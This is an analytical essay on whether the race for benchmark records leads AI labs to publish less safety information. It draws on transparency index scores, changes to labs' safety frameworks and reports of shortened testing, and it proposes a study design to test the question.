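Each model launches only once, so nobody can observe the same launch both with and without a record. Different launches can be compared, but the models also differ in other ways, especially in how dangerous they are. A record-setting model tends to have more dangerous abilities, so its developer has more tests to run and report. This extra reporting could hide a real effect of the race.

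The claim that the race for records causes the omissions is also narrower than the claim that competition reduces disclosure. A lab that fears losing customers to a rival might rush a launch even if nobody published leaderboards. Most of the direct evidence is about competition in general.

### Other reasons to leave things out

Labs have at least six other reasons for leaving details out, and each explains some checklist items better than others.

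| Explanation | Explains well | Explains badly |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Parameters, training compute, training data | Dangerous-capability results, late safety results |
| Copyright suits | Training data | Everything else |
| Fear of helping misuse | Details of dangerous-capability tests and safeguards | Parameters, whether outsiders tested the model |
| Legal liability | Dangerous-capability results, weak safeguards, training data | Parameters, training compute |
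| Few safety staff | Dangerous-capability results, outside testing, late results | Parameters, base model |
| Low priority for transparency | Items that are cheap to report and harmless to reveal | Why one lab reports fully on one model and not on another |
| Race for records | Late results, unflattering settings, a base model that would spoil a "first" | Parameters, since a large number is itself a record |

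There is a strong case that labs omit details to protect trade secrets. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July lets outside reviewers criticize the company in public but forbids them to reveal proprietary details such as "model architecture, cost, or size". For training data, copyright explains the omissions at least as well. Anthropic paid \$1.5 billion to settle Bartz v. Anthropic, and a company that lists its sources makes further suits easier to bring.

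Fear of misuse explains fewer of the omissions than companies sometimes suggest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* asked 13 companies how they protect their models from theft, which seems like a sensitive subject. Eight answered well enough to earn the point, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

Some of these explanations look the same to outsiders as the race for records. A lab that fears lawsuits and a lab that wants to protect its record would both publish flattering results and omit bad ones. A small safety team and a hurried launch would both produce a late report. The team may also be small because the company spent its money on winning the record.

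### Shorter testing at OpenAI

The best-known evidence of competitive pressure is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for safety, down from months. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and described the testing as less thorough, with fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. Some OpenAI researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons.

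Both outlets linked the cuts to OpenAI's race with its rivals. But their sources were anonymous, and people who work at a company don't always know why its managers set a schedule.

Four days later, OpenAI gave a different reason in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced changes to its safety framework. It said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up. It had built automated tests to do this and would still have experts investigate some questions in depth. This is a reasonable argument for small updates. GPT-4 was a large step up from its predecessor, and its six months of testing would be a demanding standard for a model that differs only slightly from the last one.

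But automation can't speed up every test. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models help with biology, and reported in February 2026 that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. It had also learned that a tight schedule makes tests worse. Its original policy required a full round of testing every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, after finding that teams were putting frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. Anthropic had finished one round three days late that year, and said that the extra days had improved the results.

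The Financial Times report was about testing, not publication. A lab that tests for only a week can still publish everything it finds, though it will have less to publish. OpenAI's publication record that spring was mixed. It released the Deep Research system card late, and it launched GPT-4.1 without one the day before updating its framework. In the update, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". It didn't count GPT-4.1 as a frontier model, so the promise didn't require a card for it.

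### Promises that depend on rivals

The 2025 framework also contains a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It set four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
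- It must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards, but it doesn't let OpenAI publish less. Using it would add a disclosure, since OpenAI would have to announce the change.

Another part of the update is more likely to have shortened system cards. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, so it no longer had to test whether a model could spread disinformation. It said it would handle the problem through rules on how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A lab could make this decision even if it had no competitors.

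Anthropic cited competition as one reason for rewriting its framework in February 2026 and dropping its promise to pause. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported, and the company cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation in a statement quoted by Firstpost. In its own post, Anthropic also said that tests had turned out to be too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had become less interested in safety, and that some of the safeguards it would eventually need might be impossible for one company, including a level of security that the research organization RAND called "currently not possible". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought that blaming competitive pressure oversimplified the story but wasn't wrong.

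Anthropic's remaining commitment to pause depends on other companies. It will delay a model that could automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor that will soon have one can make a strong case that its own model is safe and Anthropic can't yet make an equally strong case. It may pause in other cases but hasn't promised to.

The same rewrite expanded what Anthropic must publish. It now requires a public analysis, separate from the regular Risk Reports, when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed. A record-setting model therefore requires more reporting than a routine one. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models are just as risky, it must also publish what it knows about those rivals. But since July, Anthropic has had to show the fully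 unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

| Episode | Less testing? | Weaker safeguards or promises? | Less publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter testing at OpenAI | Yes, according to the Financial Times | Not reported | Possibly, because there is less to report |
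| OpenAI's clause on rivals | No | Yes, if a rival acts first | No, it requires a public notice |
| Anthropic's new framework | No | Yes | No, it requires more reports |

The same pattern appears across companies in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, some of them by making the pledge depend on competitors. Yet these four companies also had the four highest grades for sharing information, from B+ for Anthropic to D+ for Meta, while the other five got a D or D−. (The comparison is slightly unfair to those five, some of which never published a framework that they could weaken.)

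The difference is probably that pausing for three months could lose a lab its lead, whereas publishing a long system card takes some staff time and causes some embarrassment. A company that has just withdrawn a promise may also publish more to keep people's trust.

### One lab, different launches

Labs usually publish longer safety reports for their flagship models than for their minor ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the race for records crowded out safety reporting. OpenAI wrote a long system card for GPT-6 Astra and none for GPT-4.1. Anthropic promised an additional report on the risk of sabotage for every frontier model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, and published the one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

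This counts against the strongest version of the claim, in which a lab chasing a record neglects safety reporting. It is weaker evidence against a moderate version, because flagships are more dangerous and both the law and the labs' own policies require more safety reporting for them. Astra's card might have been even longer in a less competitive market.

Comparing two versions of the same flagship model is fairer, because they are about equally dangerous. The higher-scoring version sometimes has less safety documentation. OpenAI didn't rerun its safety tests for GPT-5 Pro, and Google DeepMind's list of model cards includes Gemini 4 Argon but not the stronger Carbon. The race for records could explain these omissions, but so could the simpler possibility that a developer tests one version and treats the result as good enough for the others. Not every developer does this, since Meta tested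 its extra-reasoning mode separately.

Omissions are also common for products that rarely make headlines. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 AI agents, including chatbots, web browsers and tools for office work. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no data from outside tests. Only four had their own system card. Some of the others run on models that have cards, but those cards may not cover the risks of an agent that can click, buy and send email. Few of these products can have been competing for a benchmark record, so something else must explain many of the gaps.

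### One model, at launch and later

Following one model over time avoids the problem of comparing a dangerous model with a safer one. A record is most valuable on launch day, so if it causes labs to neglect safety reporting, the missing material should appear once the excitement has passed.

Labs often publish safety details after a model's release. Google, xAI and DeepSeek all did so for well-known 2025 models, weeks or months later. But by then staff had had more time, outsiders had complained, and in DeepSeek's case reviewers at *Nature* had asked for more. Any of these could explain the late results, even if the race for records played no part in the delay.

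Google's later technical report on Gemini 2.5 added safety results, and a hurried launch is a plausible reason they came late. But when the transparency index scored Google that autumn, the company still earned no points for basic information about the model, a category that includes its size. A deadline can't explain that, so Google had evidently decided to keep the size secret. A lasting policy of secrecy is also the better explanation for missing compute figures.

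### Labs that want the same records

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all present their flagships as the best in the world at something. The 2025 transparency index scored one model from each, and its category scores convert into these counts of disclosures:

| Category (number of possible points) | Anthropic: Claude 4 | OpenAI: o3 | Google: Gemini 2.5 | xAI: Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (4) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
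| Risks (5) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Safeguards built into the model (5) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Training compute (9) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The four labs were almost equally secretive about compute. Google and xAI each earned a single point there, for disclosing that they owned the computers. The four also scored equally on capabilities, where the index gives points for making scores reproducible as well as for publishing them on time. Their scores on risks and safeguards ranged from most of the points to none.

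All four companies face pressure to set records, which could explain why they all keep compute secret but not why their safety rows differ. Those differences must depend partly on something specific to each company, such as its managers' priorities or the size of its safety team. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI in 2026, nearly a year after the dispute over Grok 4. xAI could have afforded one, so its shortage of safety staff reflects its priorities.

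One objection is that the four companies may not be under equal pressure to compete. xAI started years after the others and had more catching up to do, and developers who are behind may take more risks. The number of records a company announces doesn't measure how badly it needs the next one. The scores are also from 2025, and Google's would probably be higher today.

### Developers that seek no records

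Some developers don't compete for the top benchmark scores. If the race were the main cause of the omissions, these developers should disclose more about safety than those that do compete.

| | Discloses much about risks | Discloses little about risks |
|---|---|---|
| Competes for top scores | Anthropic, OpenAI (3 of 5 points each) | xAI (0 of 5) |
| Doesn't compete for top scores | IBM (5 of 5) | Midjourney (0 of 5) |

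IBM fits the prediction. It was the only company whose risk tests outsiders could fully reproduce, and it also published its model's cost, about \$10 million, including \$2 million for the main training run. Midjourney doesn't fit, because it was the only one of the 13 companies that published no capability evaluations, so it can hardly have been racing for benchmark records. Apertus, the open Swiss model, doesn't fit either, because it was released without dangerous-capability results.

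Every cell of the table is occupied, so a race for records is neither necessary for silence about risks nor enough to cause it. The race could still make silence more likely, but a handful of companies is too few to tell. IBM also differs from OpenAI in its customers and in the power of its models, and either difference could explain its openness.

### Is it each company's choice?

The transparency index concludes that scores mostly reflect the priority each company gives to transparency, rather than systemic pressures. It accepts that copyright suits and spending on computing discourage disclosure, but argues mainly that such pressures can't account for a range from 14 to 95 points. Even without IBM, Midjourney and Mistral, it reports, every large category about how companies build their models has one company near 90% and another at 0%.

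Their figures support this for how companies acquire data and for compute, but not for the properties of the data, such as its size and languages. Writer has the highest score on data properties after IBM, with 40%. Nearly every company withholds that information, which looks more like the result of a shared pressure than of separate choices.

Better support for the researchers' view comes from how companies responded to their draft scores. On average, companies clarified or added information on 18.9 of the 100 indicators and gained nearly 10 points. Some of the gain came from correcting misunderstandings, but much of this information must have been harmless to release, and companies hadn't bothered until someone asked. Low priority can explain that, while trade secrets, lawsuits and a desire for records can't. Only seven of the 23 companies the researchers approached agreed to write a transparency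 report, half as many as the year before, and one that declined said its team was too busy.

However, the researchers inferred priorities instead of measuring them, which weakens the argument. They relied on differences between companies that shared pressures didn't explain, but uneven pressures could also produce those differences. For example, IBM's customers ask about data, and xAI's mostly don't. The race can also cause omissions by lowering transparency's priority, as it does when managers care above all about the next record.

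The leading labs are so uniformly silent about compute and data that shared commercial and legal pressures are the best explanation. But their safety reporting varies widely, so each company's own choices must matter a lot, and the race for records may influence those choices.

### The study that would settle more

No published study appears to have tested whether rivals' launches lead to later or less detailed safety reports. The closest work, *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), is theoretical. It observes that safety frameworks cover whether to release a model but not when, and it analyzes how long defenders should have a model before everyone else gets it.

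Some evidence suggests that labs react quickly to each other's records. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. If a lab can redirect its researchers that fast over a rumor, it could plausibly also pull people away from a system card after a rival's launch, but someone would have to check whether this happens.

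The raw material is public. A researcher would list every significant release by the main labs since 2023, with the launch date, the date of the first safety results and any record claimed. Archived web pages would show what each document contained on the day, before any corrections. Two people who didn't know what rivals had been doing would then score each document on the last four items of the release checklist. A simple model for release $j$ by lab $i$ would be

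$$S_{ij} = a_i + bR_{ij} + cD_{ij} + dL_{ij} + \text{error}.$$

$S$ is the safety score, and $a_i$ is the lab's usual score, which accounts for lasting differences in priorities. $R$ is 1 if a rival announced a record in the two weeks before the launch and 0 otherwise. $D$ measures how dangerous the model is, using tests that outsiders run identically on every model, and $L$ indicates whether a disclosure law applied. If the race for records reduces disclosure, $b$ should be negative.

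Timing would be the main difficulty. Labs try to launch ahead of each other, so a lab that expects a rival's announcement may rush out its own model the day before, and the analysis above would wrongly count that as a quiet period. Using rival launches that took everyone by surprise would give cleaner results. The researcher could also run the same analysis on parameter counts. Reporting them takes no time, so a rival's launch shouldn't affect whether labs do it. If it appeared to, the method would be picking up something other than the rush to launch.

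The sample would need to be fairly large. Suppose that safety results are missing on launch day for 20% of releases in quiet periods and 40% of those that follow a rival's record. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.6)}{(0.4 - 0.2)^2} \approx 78$$

releases of each kind. Adding China's many releases wouldn't help much, because so few of them come with safety results at launch that a rival's record could hardly push the figure lower. For releases covered by California's law since January 2026, the contents of the reports would be more revealing than their dates, because the law now sets the deadline.

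Even a clear result would show only that labs publish less after a rival's record. The cause could be the race for records or a general fear of losing business, and telling them apart would require internal documents. Dated drafts of a system card would show which results a lab already had on launch day and what it cut, and messages between managers might show why. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may eventually make some of these documents public.
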